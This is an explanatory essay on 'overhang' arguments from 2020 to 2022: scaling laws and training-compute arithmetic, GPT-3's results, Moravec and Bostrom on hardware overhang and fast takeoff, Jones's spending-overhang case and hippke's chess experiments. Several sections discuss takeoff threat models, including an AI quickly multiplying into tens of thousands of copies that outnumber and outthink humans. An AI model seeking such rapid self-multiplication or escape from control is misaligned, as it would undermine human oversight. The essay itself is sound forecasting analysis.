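# Hardware and compute overhang arguments after GPT-3, 2020–2022

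## GPT-3, scaling laws and how training compute is counted

In artificial intelligence, an overhang is a gap between what existing resources could produce and what people have built with them. The idea is older than today's language models, but it drew new attention after May 2020, when OpenAI described GPT-3, a language model over a hundred times the size of its predecessor, GPT-2. The computing for GPT-3 cost a few million dollars, which is little for a large company and almost nothing for a state. Some people concluded that far stronger systems were already affordable and might arrive suddenly. Judging that conclusion requires a rough idea of how much computing a model needs and how much additional computing improves it, and a reader can work out both by hand.

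### Counting the work

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token is a word or a piece of one, and GPT-3's tokens average about 0.7 of a word. The model's predictions depend on adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, the model predicts tokens in real text, and an algorithm works out how each parameter contributed to the error, then adjusts it slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Researchers write N for the number of parameters and D for the number of training tokens. For GPT-3, N is 175 billion and D is 300 billion.

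The usual score for such a model is its loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to each actual next token, averaged over a long text. Loss is measured in nats per token, and lower is better. A loss of 1.73 nats, roughly GPT-3's level, corresponds to about the uncertainty of a choice among five or six equally likely tokens. No model can reach zero, because text is never fully predictable.

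Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication. (The similar term "FLOPS" usually means operations per second, a measure of chip speed, and people often confuse the two.) Because the totals are so large, OpenAI's researchers preferred to count in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP.

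Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, set out a rule for estimating the total without running anything. When the model makes a prediction, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, which gives 2N operations. Working backwards through the model to find out how to adjust the parameters costs about twice as much again, another 4N. So each training token costs about 6N operations, and a whole run costs

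C ≈ 6 × N × D.

The rule leaves out part of the attention mechanism, the step in which the model relates each token to the earlier ones. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, put that omission at typically less than 10% of the total for the models they compared. With the slightly more exact figure of 174.6 billion parameters, their sum for GPT-3 is

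6 × (174.6 × 10^9) × (300 × 10^9) ≈ 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP,

and dividing by 8.64 × 10^19 gives about 3,640 petaflop/s-days. GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, had taken tens of petaflop/s-days.

Because the rule multiplies parameters (N) by training tokens (D), a small model trained on many tokens can use as much compute as a large model trained on few. RoBERTa-Large, an earlier language model with 355 million parameters, was trained on 2 trillion tokens. A smaller version of GPT-3, with 2.7 billion parameters, was trained on 300 billion. Both runs took around 50 petaflop/s-days. Developers therefore have to choose how to split a compute budget between N and D, and this choice becomes important later.

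The time and price of a training run depend on the chips used as well as the FLOP count. In *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model*, a technical overview for the cloud-computing company Lambda, Li assumed that an Nvidia V100 chip does 28 trillion operations a second and estimated that training GPT-3 on one would take 355 years and cost $4.6 million at the lowest rental price Li could find. A thousand such chips would need a little over four months. A single chip also could not have held the model, because GPT-3's parameters fill 700 gigabytes at four bytes each, and the most memory on any chip Li considered was 48 gigabytes. OpenAI split the model across many V100s in a cluster that Microsoft provided.

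### What Kaplan and colleagues found

Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, published their study in January 2020, four months before GPT-3. They trained a large number of Transformers, the type of neural network to which the GPT models belong, ranging from under a thousand parameters to 1.5 billion, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of text. Then they looked for what determined the loss. The internal layout of the network turned out to matter surprisingly little: with N held fixed, quite different combinations of depth and width changed the loss by only a few per cent. What mattered was scale, and it mattered in a very regular way. When the budget went to a model of the best size and there was enough text, the loss followed

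L(C) = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050,

with C in petaflop/s-days. A relation of this form, in which one quantity varies as a fixed power of another, is a power law. The large constant depends on how one cuts text into tokens and has no deeper meaning. The exponent, 0.050, is the interesting part.

This exponent is very small. Doubling the compute lowers the loss by a little over 3%, and ten times the compute lowers it by about 11%. Halving the loss takes twenty doublings of compute, a factor of about a million, as Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) points out. By this measure the returns to compute are poor, but they are extremely steady. The fit held over eight orders of magnitude of compute, and Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of it bending at the top end. They said it must bend eventually, and roughly estimated that their own formulas would start to contradict each other not far above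 GPT-3's compute. They also had no theory of why the law held, and admitted that without one it was hard to know when to trust it.

From the same data, Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the best model size grows with compute as C^0.73 and the amount of text only as about C^0.27, so someone with ten times the compute should build a model about five times larger and train it on about twice as much text. This favors size even though, in their fits, loss falls slightly faster with added data than with added parameters. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a later survey, explains that a larger model needs fewer tokens to reach the same loss, which offsets part of the compute spent on size. For the same reason, Kaplan and colleagues advised stopping training early, with the loss still about 10% above its final value. They estimated that a large model stopped at that point needed 65% less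 compute than a smaller one trained almost to the end for the same result.

Under this advice, the optimal number of successive training steps barely rose with the compute budget, growing as C^0.03. Nearly all the additional text could go into larger batches, meaning more text processed in parallel before each adjustment of the parameters. On paper, then, a much bigger run needed many more chips but hardly any more sequential steps. This bears directly on sudden jumps, because someone with the money would not have to wait proportionally longer for the result. This reasoning depends on a large assumption, that the chips could work together efficiently.

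OpenAI followed the advice with GPT-3, which was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter. Rae, Vinyals, Sifre and colleagues (2022) later overturned that advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, finding that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. But in 2020 and 2021, people who pictured a much more expensive model mainly pictured a much larger one.

### What GPT-3 added

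The largest model in the Kaplan study was about the size of GPT-2, so a prediction for anything a hundred times larger was an extrapolation. Brown and colleagues tested that extrapolation with GPT-3. They trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each on 300 billion tokens, and plotted loss against compute. The earlier trend continued for two more orders of magnitude, with at most a slight departure from the curve.

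The GPT-3 paper's own fitted line was 2.57 × C^−0.048, with almost the same slope as before. At 3,640 petaflop/s-days it gives the 1.73 nats quoted above. Gwern's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), one of the most influential arguments for further scaling, extended the line to a thousand times more compute and got 1.24. The essay also says GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss, but this is a mistake, because the GPT-2 figure of 3.3 is in bits and the GPT-3 figure is in nats. GPT-2's loss is about 2.3 nats, so the drop is closer to a quarter, and even that compares scores on different texts. If anything, the correction helps the essay's case, because a smaller fall in loss accompanied the change in what the model could do.

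That change surprised people. Until then, getting a language model to do a task well had usually meant fine-tuning it, which is further training on thousands of labelled examples of that task. Brown and colleagues left GPT-3's parameters unchanged and instead put an instruction and typically ten to a hundred worked examples into the text it was to continue, a method they called few-shot learning. Given a few example sums, GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right, along with 80% of three-digit additions and 94% of three-digit subtractions. On four-digit problems it fell to about 25%. Memorisation does not seem to explain these results, since a search of the training text found only 17 of the 2,000 three-digit additions in the test. In another test, the researchers put stray punctuation and spaces between the letters of a word and asked for the original. GPT-3 recovered 8% of the words with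 an instruction alone and about 67% after seeing examples.

The arithmetic results matter for the overhang argument because the next smaller model did much worse. With 13 billion parameters, it could do two-digit addition and subtraction only about half the time and got under 10% on everything harder. The loss curve shows no unusual change between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. Kaplan and colleagues had warned that smooth improvement in loss might hide what seemed to be qualitative changes in ability. According to Dario Amodei, an author of both papers, OpenAI had set out to build a model ten times larger than any before it, and few-shot learning "emerged". *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports the discussion at a workshop on GPT-3, where participants found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from more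 parameters and more data. Several of them expected the trend to continue well beyond GPT-3.

The paper also reported weaknesses that sceptics could cite. GPT-3 did little better than chance at deciding whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, or, on a deliberately difficult test, whether one sentence followed from another. None of the models could spell a word backwards. Over long passages GPT-3 repeated and contradicted itself. Brown and colleagues thought that training on text prediction alone would probably run into limits, perhaps soon, and that other methods would have to supplement it. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), Gwern recalled that people at first mostly scoffed at the paper, calling it a waste to train so large a model for moderate gains on benchmarks.

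### Who pays for the next point

Both OpenAI papers plot their main result with logarithmic scales on both axes. Equal distances on such a plot represent equal multiplications, so a power law appears as a straight line. In the Kaplan plots, the horizontal axis covers many powers of ten and the vertical axis, as Forethought notes, covers about half of one, but the plots stretch both to fit the same box. The line runs from corner to corner, which can easily mislead because each further step of the same length along it takes ten times the resources of the last.

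Still, the fitted line lets a prospective buyer estimate roughly what loss a given budget will reach before spending anything, which is unusual in a research field. For a run with a hundred times GPT-3's compute, or 364,000 petaflop/s-days, the predicted loss is about 1.39 nats, a fifth lower than GPT-3's. On the 2020 advice, the model would have around 5 trillion parameters and train on about a trillion tokens. On paper, such a run needed no new idea, only someone to fund it, and the measurements up to GPT-3 gave no particular reason to stop there. OpenAI's own resources were limited. After a bug left some benchmark questions in GPT-3's training data, Brown and colleagues reported that the cost of training made it infeasible to repeat the run.

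A buyer of compute could use the plot to estimate the loss a model would reach, but not which tasks the model could do. Nobody had a formula for turning a loss of 1.39 nats into a list of tasks, and the jump in arithmetic performance was a reason to think such a formula would be hard to find.

People who accepted the same scaling curve disagreed about why nobody had paid for the next, larger training run. Some thought the money was available and only conviction was lacking, so a run a hundred times larger could come at any time. Others thought small budgets were sensible because a lower loss might not be worth the price. Still others expected engineering skill, chips or text to run short before money did.

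## What "overhang" meant before and after GPT-3

Before GPT-3, writers who used the word "overhang" mostly worried about a surplus of computers that could run an AI once somebody had invented it. In 2020 the worry shifted to a surplus of money that could be spent on training one. The two are easy to confuse because in both cases the world has more computing power than AI developers use. But a large surplus of one kind doesn't imply a large surplus of the other, and they lead to different expectations about what happens next.

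### Waiting for cheap machines

The idea of overhang predates the term. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) estimated that a robot vision program could match the retina at about 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times larger than the retina, so he estimated that human-level performance would take 100 million MIPS. The largest supercomputers of 1998 reached a few million MIPS, and he expected their successors ten years later to have more than enough.

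He did not expect anyone to use them for AI. He thought a twenty-million-dollar machine would be more useful for other work, mostly simulating physics, than for imitating one human being when millions of real ones were available. AI research would have to wait until a machine with the power of a brain cost about $1,000, which on the trend of the time meant the 2020s. Sufficient hardware would therefore exist for more than a decade before anyone used it for AI. *The Scaling Hypothesis* later described this gap as a hardware overhang.

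The economist Robin Hanson asked why, if computing power determines how fast AI advances, the field should not fire most of its researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest. In a reply published with Hanson (1998) in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, Moravec answered that the field had never had the money. The few millions it had spent over decades would not have bought one serious supercomputer, and most such machines were in nuclear weapons laboratories or at the National Security Agency. In his toy model, a thousand researchers with ordinary workstations get human-level AI in year 20, and ten researchers with supercomputers could have it in year 14. But he doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error in that time, and he conceded that if a few researchers suddenly received enormous computing power, other bottlenecks would limit them. Much of the later argument about GPT-3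 already appears in this exchange, including the reply that engineering might be scarcer than money.

### Late software and many copies

The word "overhang" arose from a different concern, about what happens after someone succeeds in building human-level AI. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, examined forecasts like Moravec's, which assume that human-level software will follow within a couple of decades of cheap human-level hardware. Sandberg used the phrase "hardware overhang" in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a blog post that set out their argument the day after they presented it.

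If hardware is the bottleneck, the first human-level AI will run on roughly the biggest machine its makers can afford. They will have little computing power left for more copies, and further growth will depend on better chips. If software is the bottleneck, hardware will keep improving for years while researchers look for the missing ideas. By the time they find them, a machine that can run one human-level AI will be cheap, so the makers can run a great many copies at once, or faster or larger versions. Someone pessimistic about software should therefore expect AI to come late but very abruptly, and Sandberg thought it hard to argue coherently for an arrival that was both late and smooth.

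Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon called the same surplus a "computing overhang" in their 2012 chapter *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*. In *Why We Need Friendly AI*, Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) briefly argued for general readers that if the algorithms prove very hard to develop while Moore's law continues, "tremendous amounts of cheap computing power" will be available to run the software once it is finished. AIs could then quickly outnumber humans, and they might think thousands or millions of times faster.

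Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, also from 2014, put the idea in its best-known context, the question of how long takeoff, the passage from human-level AI to something far beyond it, would last. In his model, the rate of improvement is the effort put into improving the system divided by the difficulty of improving it, which he called recalcitrance. A hardware overhang lowers the difficulty because a project can multiply its computing power by buying or renting more machines, without any new ideas. This was one of his reasons for thinking a takeoff of days or months more likely than one of decades. He also allowed for the opposite case, in which a large project builds the first human-level system on expensive supercomputers and nobody can cheaply add more.

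The research group AI Impacts defines the term in much the same way. In AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang*, the situation is one where enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when the software arrives, so that one such system soon means a large number. Written as a ratio,

hardware overhang = compute available for running AI ÷ compute needed to run one copy.

Before GPT-3, the definition of "overhang" did not mention training. Writers who used the term mostly pictured AI as a program that somebody would eventually work out how to write, and they cared about how much compute it would take to run.

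Readers of Bostrom soon objected that the surplus would probably be gone by the time it mattered. *Superintelligence 6*, a 2014 instalment of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, includes a comment to the effect that if extra hardware is cheap and helpful, and can partly substitute for good software, it would be surprising for developers not to have bought a lot of it already on the way to human level. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* argues more bluntly that a hardware overhang supposes researchers are content to "leave money on the table". The objection seems good, but it assumes that developers know more hardware will help before they spend the money.

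### A surplus of money

After GPT-3, some people concluded that developers had not known what they could already build. *Are we in an AI overhang?* (Jones, July 2020) defines an overhang as a situation in which people have been able to build transformative AI (roughly, AI that would remake the economy) for some time, but haven't because nobody realised it was possible. When somebody does realise, the result is far more capable than anyone expected. Jones feared that this was the present situation. To check, he compared the cost of GPT-3 with the yearly budgets of large technology companies, which seemed to him to leave room for a hundredfold scale-up.

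In the older story the software is missing and the hardware is waiting for it. In this one the software more or less exists, and the missing thing is a decision to pay for a bigger training run. "Spending overhang" is a better name for it:

spending overhang = largest training compute someone could soon afford ÷ training compute of the largest run so far.

With GPT-3 as the largest run, a value of 100 means that somebody could soon pay for a run of about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The definition has to include "soon", by which Jones meant months, because falling chip prices eventually make almost any run affordable.

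Jones originally defined an overhang in terms of the ability to build transformative AI, but this ratio shows only how much larger the next run could be. To infer that ability from the ratio, a reader has to accept some form of the scaling hypothesis, the claim that simple neural networks grow steadily more intelligent with more compute and data. Someone who doubts this hypothesis can accept every budget figure and still deny that there is an overhang in Jones's sense.

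The old name also stayed in use, which added to the confusion. *The Scaling Hypothesis* uses "hardware overhang" for the situation after GPT-3, and infers from it that the limiting factor is now less hardware than people, because Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind already had the machines and the budgets. The same essay uses the phrase for Moravec's supercomputers. In both cases the hardware existed and was doing other work. But Moravec's colleagues could not have obtained a supercomputer, whereas the essay argues that Google and DeepMind had what they needed and lacked the conviction to use it.

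### How many copies of GPT-3?

GPT-3 also provided a concrete case to which the older ratio could be applied. Training a neural network takes far more computing power than running it, so anyone with enough hardware to train such a system has enough to run many copies of it. Moravec had foreseen a similar arrangement in 1998, in which big computers "at the factory", perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the one inside a robot, would do the learning once and every robot would receive a copy of the result.

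The arithmetic is short. Of the 6N operations that each training token costs, someone who only wants output pays just the 2N for the prediction. So the operations that train a model of N parameters on D tokens would, if spent on running it, generate

6ND ÷ 2N = 3D tokens,

which for GPT-3 is 900 billion. To do the training in 30 days, the hardware has to sustain about 1.2 × 10^17 FLOP per second. Generating a token takes 2 × 175 billion, or 3.5 × 10^11 FLOP. Dividing one by the other gives roughly 350,000 tokens a second, or some 240,000 words. If a "copy" means one stream of text at ten tokens a second, which is faster than anybody types, the owner of the cluster could start about 35,000 copies on the day training ended.

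That is an upper limit, because it ignores memory. To produce each token, the chips have to read all the parameters from memory, which can easily take longer than the arithmetic unless they process many texts together. Still, a separate rough estimate gives a similar result. Jones took the GPT-3 paper's figure of 0.4 kilowatt-hours of electricity per hundred pages of output, guessed that hardware costs about five times as much as electricity, and arrived at 500 pages per dollar. At that price, the roughly $5 million spent on training GPT-3 would buy 2.5 billion pages. The 900 billion tokens above come to about 1.3 billion pages of 500 words, about half as many, which is good agreement for such loose guesses.

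The number of parameters cancels out of the formula, so the number of copies a training cluster can run depends on how much text the model learned from and how long the training took. Suppose a developer uses a hundred times GPT-3's compute over the same 30 days. Under the 2020 advice to put most of the compute into model size, the amount of training text grows about 3.5 times, and so does the number of copies. Under the 2022 recommendation to increase size and data in equal proportion, the number of copies grows tenfold.

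This undermines one half of the 2010 argument. Shulman and Sandberg expected that an AI built at the limit of its makers' budget would leave them with little hardware for further copies, so an early arrival would be gentle. That follows if running the AI takes most of the hardware. With a system like GPT-3, training takes far more compute than running a copy, and the cluster is free once training ends. A developer could use up the whole spending overhang and still have enough hardware to run tens of thousands of copies. That number would be proportionally lower for a system that needed to generate a great deal of text before each useful answer. The large share of compute that goes to training also weakens the objection that developers would already be using all the hardware they could get, since they might well be using it to train.

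None of this made GPT-3 dangerous in the way Bostrom had in mind. GPT-3 could not spell a word backwards, and running 35,000 copies of it would not change that. The ratio matters only once a single copy is capable enough to be worth running in large numbers.

### Old chess machines, new chess program

"Overhang" has a further use, in which the thing going to waste is the potential of the hardware already at work. LessWrong's *Computing Overhang*, an entry in the wiki of an online forum where much of this discussion took place, defines it as a situation where new algorithms can exploit existing computing power far more efficiently than the old ones did. As a ratio,

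algorithmic overhang = compute used ÷ compute the best method would need for the same result.

The fraction's denominator, what the best method would need, is unknown until somebody finds that method. One can therefore measure an algorithmic overhang only in retrospect, by estimating how well the best method known now would have worked at the earlier date. The LessWrong entry gives an example from a 2010 report by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Between 1988 and 2003, computers became 43 million times faster at solving a benchmark problem in production planning. Better hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for a factor of 43,000.

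In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), a forum user called hippke did the experiment properly for chess. Hippke started from the 1997 match in which IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue was a supercomputer with 30 processors and 480 special-purpose chess chips, running algorithms that were simple by later standards. Hippke wanted to know how small a machine could have won with a modern program.

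The program was Stockfish 8, one of the strongest conventional chess engines. Hippke had it play about 10,000 games against slowed-down versions of itself and against older engines, limiting the number of positions it could examine. He then used old benchmarks to work out which historical computers would have reached each speed. On current hardware, Stockfish rated about 3,400 on the Elo scale, the standard measure of playing strength. It dropped to Kasparov's level, 2,850, at 68 million instructions per second (MIPS). A 100 MHz Intel 486, a desktop chip from 1994, runs at about 70 MIPS. By this estimate, an ordinary office computer with the right software could have beaten Kasparov three years before Deep Blue did. Hippke put the overhang at slightly more than ten years of hardware progress at its widest, or two to three orders of magnitude in compute.

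A year later, after questions from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, hippke reran the test. The first version had compared machines by their MIPS ratings. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (Hippke, 2021) instead used recorded speeds of Stockfish on old processors. By this estimate, Stockfish reached Kasparov's level on a home computer from 1997 rather than 1994. The chess programs people had on their home computers reached that level in about 2006, so the gap was nine or ten years, whereas hippke now read the earlier chart as showing closer to fifteen. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, nine or ten years is a factor of 64 to 100, which is at or slightly below the bottom of the original range.

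The rerun also shows that the overhang shrinks on very old machines because good methods need a minimum amount of computing to work well. At the top of the range, halving the number of positions Stockfish could examine per move, from 17.5 million, lowered its rating by only 14 Elo points. At the bottom, going from about 8,500 positions to 4,300 lowered its rating by 335 points.

Hippke suggested that future algorithms would get two to three orders of magnitude more out of today's hardware in AI generally. One board game is weak evidence for such a broad claim, and the planning benchmark gives a much larger number, so the gain evidently varies between problems. The chess result also concerns the compute needed to run a program, while the question about GPT-3 was mainly whether a better method could have trained the same model with less compute. Conventional engines also seem to suit old machines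 better than neural networks do. Leela Chess Zero, a neural-network engine, needed about twice Stockfish's compute to reach 3,000 Elo on a 1990s Pentium, and hippke noted that some older machines could not have run the larger networks at all.

As noted in the discussion of the 2021 experiment, Stockfish's developers test their changes by having the program play thousands of fast games against itself. The better chess algorithm would have run on a 1997 computer, but they found it using much more computing than a 1997 programmer had. If that is typical, people at the time could not have exploited some of what looks in hindsight like an overhang.

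### The argument over the word

In *Taboo "compute overhang"*, Stein-Perlman (2023) proposed giving up the word "overhang" because researchers were using several different definitions. Stein-Perlman had asked some friends what "hardware overhang" meant and got different answers. The most common was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists.

Stein-Perlman thought this the least useful of these meanings. The reasoning given in the discussion under the post is that arbitrarily good methods could train human-level AI on very little hardware, so in some sense enough hardware has existed for a long time, but that fact has no useful implications. A forecaster needs to know how much compute developers use and how much they could use. Stein-Perlman preferred that people say what they meant each time instead of using the term. If they insisted on keeping it, Stein-Perlman's preferred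 meaning was that an overhang exists to the extent that "the largest training runs could quickly be scaled up", which is the spending overhang without an explicit mention of money.

One respondent pointed out that this definition had little to do with the question Bostrom had used the term to address. Bostrom's takeoff begins when someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at about human level in all areas. Christiano had since popularised the view that takeoff starts earlier, with AI speeding up progress before AGI exists. The respondent proposed splitting the term because the two views require different definitions of overhang.

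On this proposal, a pre-AGI overhang exists to the degree that developers could find an algorithm that gets them to AGI before they have scaled training runs to the largest size attainable at short notice. Current methods, with obvious adjustments, might already suffice at some affordable scale, which in the terms used above requires only a spending overhang. Or current methods might fall short, but a discoverable insight would make AGI possible at an affordable scale, which requires an algorithmic overhang as well.

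In the reply, the commenter first described the post-AGI overhang as the gap between the compute used to build the first AGI and the compute a more efficient design would need. After a question from another reader, the commenter corrected this to a gap in intelligence between the first AGI and the system that AI-assisted research could quickly produce with the same training compute. By this definition, the overhang should be smaller if AGI comes sooner and is therefore built with less compute. This bears on whether slowing AI development makes it safer.

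Even this careful version leaves out the word's original meaning. Bostrom's hardware overhang was a stock of machines that could run more copies of the first human-level AI without any improvement in its design. If a developer's first system were already as good as its training compute allowed, the developer would have no post-AGI overhang in the reply's sense, but could still have the training cluster free to run more copies.

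## The view that a hundredfold scale-up was affordable at once

The argument that there was money for much larger training runs is a little older than GPT-3. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a 2018 analysis of how much compute well-known AI systems had used, estimated that the compute in the largest training runs had grown about tenfold a year since 2012. The hardware for the biggest runs still cost only single-digit millions of dollars to buy, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware. Companies also used most of their neural-network compute to run models, so they could switch existing chips to training if they expected enough profit. In 2020 some people thought GPT-3 had given companies a reason to do so.

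### Jones's argument

Jones put the case in July 2020, in *Are we in an AI overhang?*. It comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. GPT-3 is the first AI system with obvious and immediate economic value.
2. Its cost is trivial for a large technology company.
3. Models of this kind will keep improving as they get bigger.
4. So GPT-3 will set off projects a hundred times larger at Google, Facebook and similar companies, within months.

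Most of the post is about cost. Jones put GPT-3's cost at $5 million for computing and perhaps $10 million for salaries. Google, Amazon and Microsoft together spent roughly $100 billion a year on research and capital equipment. Given those budgets, he thought spending about $1 billion on a model a hundred times larger was entirely plausible.

He said much less about economic value, and readers objected. One could not see what Google would use GPT-3 for and doubted that a little more accuracy would justify the expense. Another replied that GPT-3 could turn web pages and advertisements into numerical summaries for Google's search and advertising systems, where a small improvement might be worth billions. That gives Google a reason to want a better language model, but Google was already using one in search, and this argument doesn't show that the next one should be a hundred times larger.

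Jones mentioned only at the end that he was assuming performance would keep improving. The GPT-3 paper gives better evidence for this assumption. A doubling of model size between two earlier record-holders had raised the score on LAMBADA, a test in which the model supplies the last word of a passage, by only 1.5%. Some researchers took this as a sign that ever larger hardware and datasets were not the way forward. GPT-3 then scored 76%, up from the previous best of 68%, and 86% with worked examples in the prompt. Before GPT-3, Gwern had also thought that the scaling curves were starting to bend, and that by 100 billion parameters further scaling might be hard to justify.

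The conclusion also depends on executives changing their minds. Jones thought they only had to stop treating language models as "cutesy blue-sky research" and start counting the quarters until a profit. A commenter on the post described the decision as a bet. If there is a 30% chance that Google is right not to scale up, then $1 billion buys a 70% chance of being first to market with a trillion-dollar technology, an expected return of 700 times the stake. Even a 1% chance would give an expected return of ten times the stake, so the case for betting depends much less on the probability than on the prize, since the winner keeps the trillion only if its competitors can't soon train an equivalent model.

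### What else might have stood in the way

Besides money, Jones considered seven possible constraints, and he dismissed three of them fairly quickly.

Jones did not expect training text to run short. By his reading of the scaling laws, a model with a thousand times GPT-3's compute would need about 10 trillion tokens, and he reckoned that the world's 130 million books alone held more words than that. Running costs would rise to about $2 a page, which is still cheap compared with a human writer. This figure assumes that the model becomes a thousand times larger. Under the 2020 guidance, a thousand times the compute calls for a model only about 155 times larger, and a page would cost nearer 30 cents. Jones also considered the risk that competition between many companies with similar models would drive their profits towards zero, since trained models lack the legal protection that drug companies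 have for their products. He doubted that this would matter while so many human-run systems remained for the models to replace.

Jones took sequence length, networking and chip supply more seriously. GPT-3 can take in at most 2,048 tokens, or about 1,400 words, and in the standard design the computation needed for attention grows with the square of the length. A 100,000-word novel is some 70 times longer, so attention across all of it would take almost 5,000 times as much computation. Jones saw many plausible ways around this. On networking, he pointed out that connecting 500,000 of Nvidia's V100 chips was a very different challenge from connecting 500. He admitted that he didn't know enough to tell whether this worry was sensible, but he guessed that people could design training algorithms to cope.

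Training GPT-3 took the equivalent of about 500 V100s running for a year. Jones valued these chips at $5 million, about 1% of Nvidia's quarterly sales to data centres, and thought that several companies scaling up a hundredfold could exhaust the supply. His figures imply a tighter limit, since a single hundredfold project would use a full quarter's sales and still take a year to train. Finishing in three months would require four times as many chips, or a whole year's sales.

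Jones conceded that any of these three problems might take more than months to solve. This weakens his argument about timing but hardly affects his claim that a larger run was affordable.

The remaining constraint was the scaling law itself. Kaplan and colleagues expected it to break down by about 10,000 petaflop/s-days, less than three times GPT-3's compute, because two of their formulas conflict. One predicts the lowest loss achievable with a given amount of compute, C, and falls as C^−0.050. The other predicts the lowest loss achievable with a given amount of text. Compute-efficient training increases the amount of text only slowly as compute grows, so this second limit falls only as about C^−0.03. The two curves cross at about 1.7 nats, and beyond that point the first formula predicts a loss lower than the second formula's minimum.

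Kaplan and colleagues conjectured that the crossing might mark the point where a model has extracted all the reliable information in natural language. GPT-3's loss was already about 1.73. If the conjecture was right, a run a hundred times larger would be very expensive and bring almost no improvement.

Jones had no good answer to this. He suggested that the limit might come from studying passages of only 1,024 tokens, and that longer ones would go further, but he thought it more likely that he was misunderstanding something. A commenter on the post replied that the crossing point was very vague, that GPT-3 was still on the curve, and that its longer passages had probably moved the crossing further out. Kaplan and colleagues allowed for a tenfold error either way, but even a crossing point ten times higher would be at 100,000 petaflop/s-days, well short of the 364,000 needed for a hundredfold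 scale-up.

Later work made the scaling laws look more general but did not establish where they stop holding. A commentary on OpenAI's next scaling study, *the scaling inconsistency*, notes that the same patterns appeared in models trained on images and mathematics problems. These patterns evidently reflect something more fundamental than the statistics of text.

### Beyond a thousandfold

Jones thought existing technology budgets could support a scale-up of 100 to 1,000 times, partly because he believed computing was available much more cheaply than the GPT-3 estimate assumed. At the top of that range, he pictured a model costing about $1 billion. He thought what happened next would depend on whether this model was obviously better than people at a wide range of economic activities, which he found plausible.

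If it was, Jones expected investment to continue through ordinary markets until the largest models took a substantial share of the world's output. A further thousandfold scale-up would raise the price of a model to $1 trillion. Existing markets could not really invest that much, and he expected commoditisation to become the limit at that point. But transformative AI might create companies worth $100 trillion, or states might take over the funding. He noted that the Apollo programme took a share of GDP that would be worth about $1 trillion today. In a more extreme case, the thousandfold model could design better algorithms and hardware. For that case he pointed to Paul Christiano's "slow takeoff", in which the world economy doubles in four years.

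He also considered the possibility that the thousandfold model would not clearly rival people. In that case, progress would slow to the Moore's-law rates of the 2010s and the world would have a "HyperGoogle". A spending overhang runs out once developers are spending all they can afford, and they then have to wait for cheaper chips or better methods.

### An old design and not much compute

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern took a similar view of the cost but put more weight on how little OpenAI had needed to do. Gwern called GPT-3 a "magnificently obsolete" design from early 2018 and thought OpenAI had kept it mostly because the software was already debugged. Brown and colleagues do describe it as GPT-2's design, except that alternate layers use a form of attention that needs less compute. OpenAI trained it only to predict the next token, using only text, and the dataset could fit on a laptop.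 If such a crude method worked this well, a developer could hope to gain from better methods as well as from a larger run.

GPT-3's training compute was not extraordinary either. More than two years earlier, in 2017, Google-owned DeepMind had used about 1,860 petaflop/s-days, by OpenAI's estimate, to train AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. GPT-3 used about twice that. OpenAI aimed for its estimate to be accurate only within a factor of two or three, so GPT-3 could have used anywhere from about two thirds to six times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. The two amounts are comparable even at the top of that range.

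OpenAI had found that the compute used in the largest training runs doubled every 3.4 months. If that trend had continued from AlphaGo Zero, the largest run of May 2020 would have used about 550 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero and 280 times as much as GPT-3. Gwern's readers could take this gap as a measure of how far companies' spending had fallen below what they could afford. It could equally mean that the trend had become too expensive to follow, since a run of that size would have cost about $1.4 billion at GPT-3's price per unit of compute.

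One reader of Jones's post objected that the price of a single run understates the cost, because researchers normally train a model many times while adjusting its settings. According to Gwern's essay, however, OpenAI was able to train GPT-3 just once because of its earlier research on scaling. Gwern also expected later runs to be cheaper. OpenAI had changed the design of its Dota 2-playing program repeatedly while building it, then trained a second version from scratch. The second version took 20% as much training and won 98% of its games against the first.

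Gwern therefore thought that only conviction was missing, and quoted Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, on the earlier history of neural networks. Sutskever said that the ideas had all existed, but people had lacked data, computing power, and then the conviction that putting them together would work.

Gwern thought that rich companies could leave even something this valuable undone, and that people were too quick to assume that anyone who has a resource will use it. In 1999 the computer scientist Jim Gray joked that supercomputers were nearing the estimated power of a brain and should therefore show intelligence any day now. He took their failure to do so as a sign that researchers were missing something fundamental. Gwern's explanation was that nobody was trying, because no owner would let a supercomputer be tied up for years with the small, repeated experiments that neural networks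 needed. By the same reasoning, the absence of a larger GPT-3 was poor evidence that one would not work.

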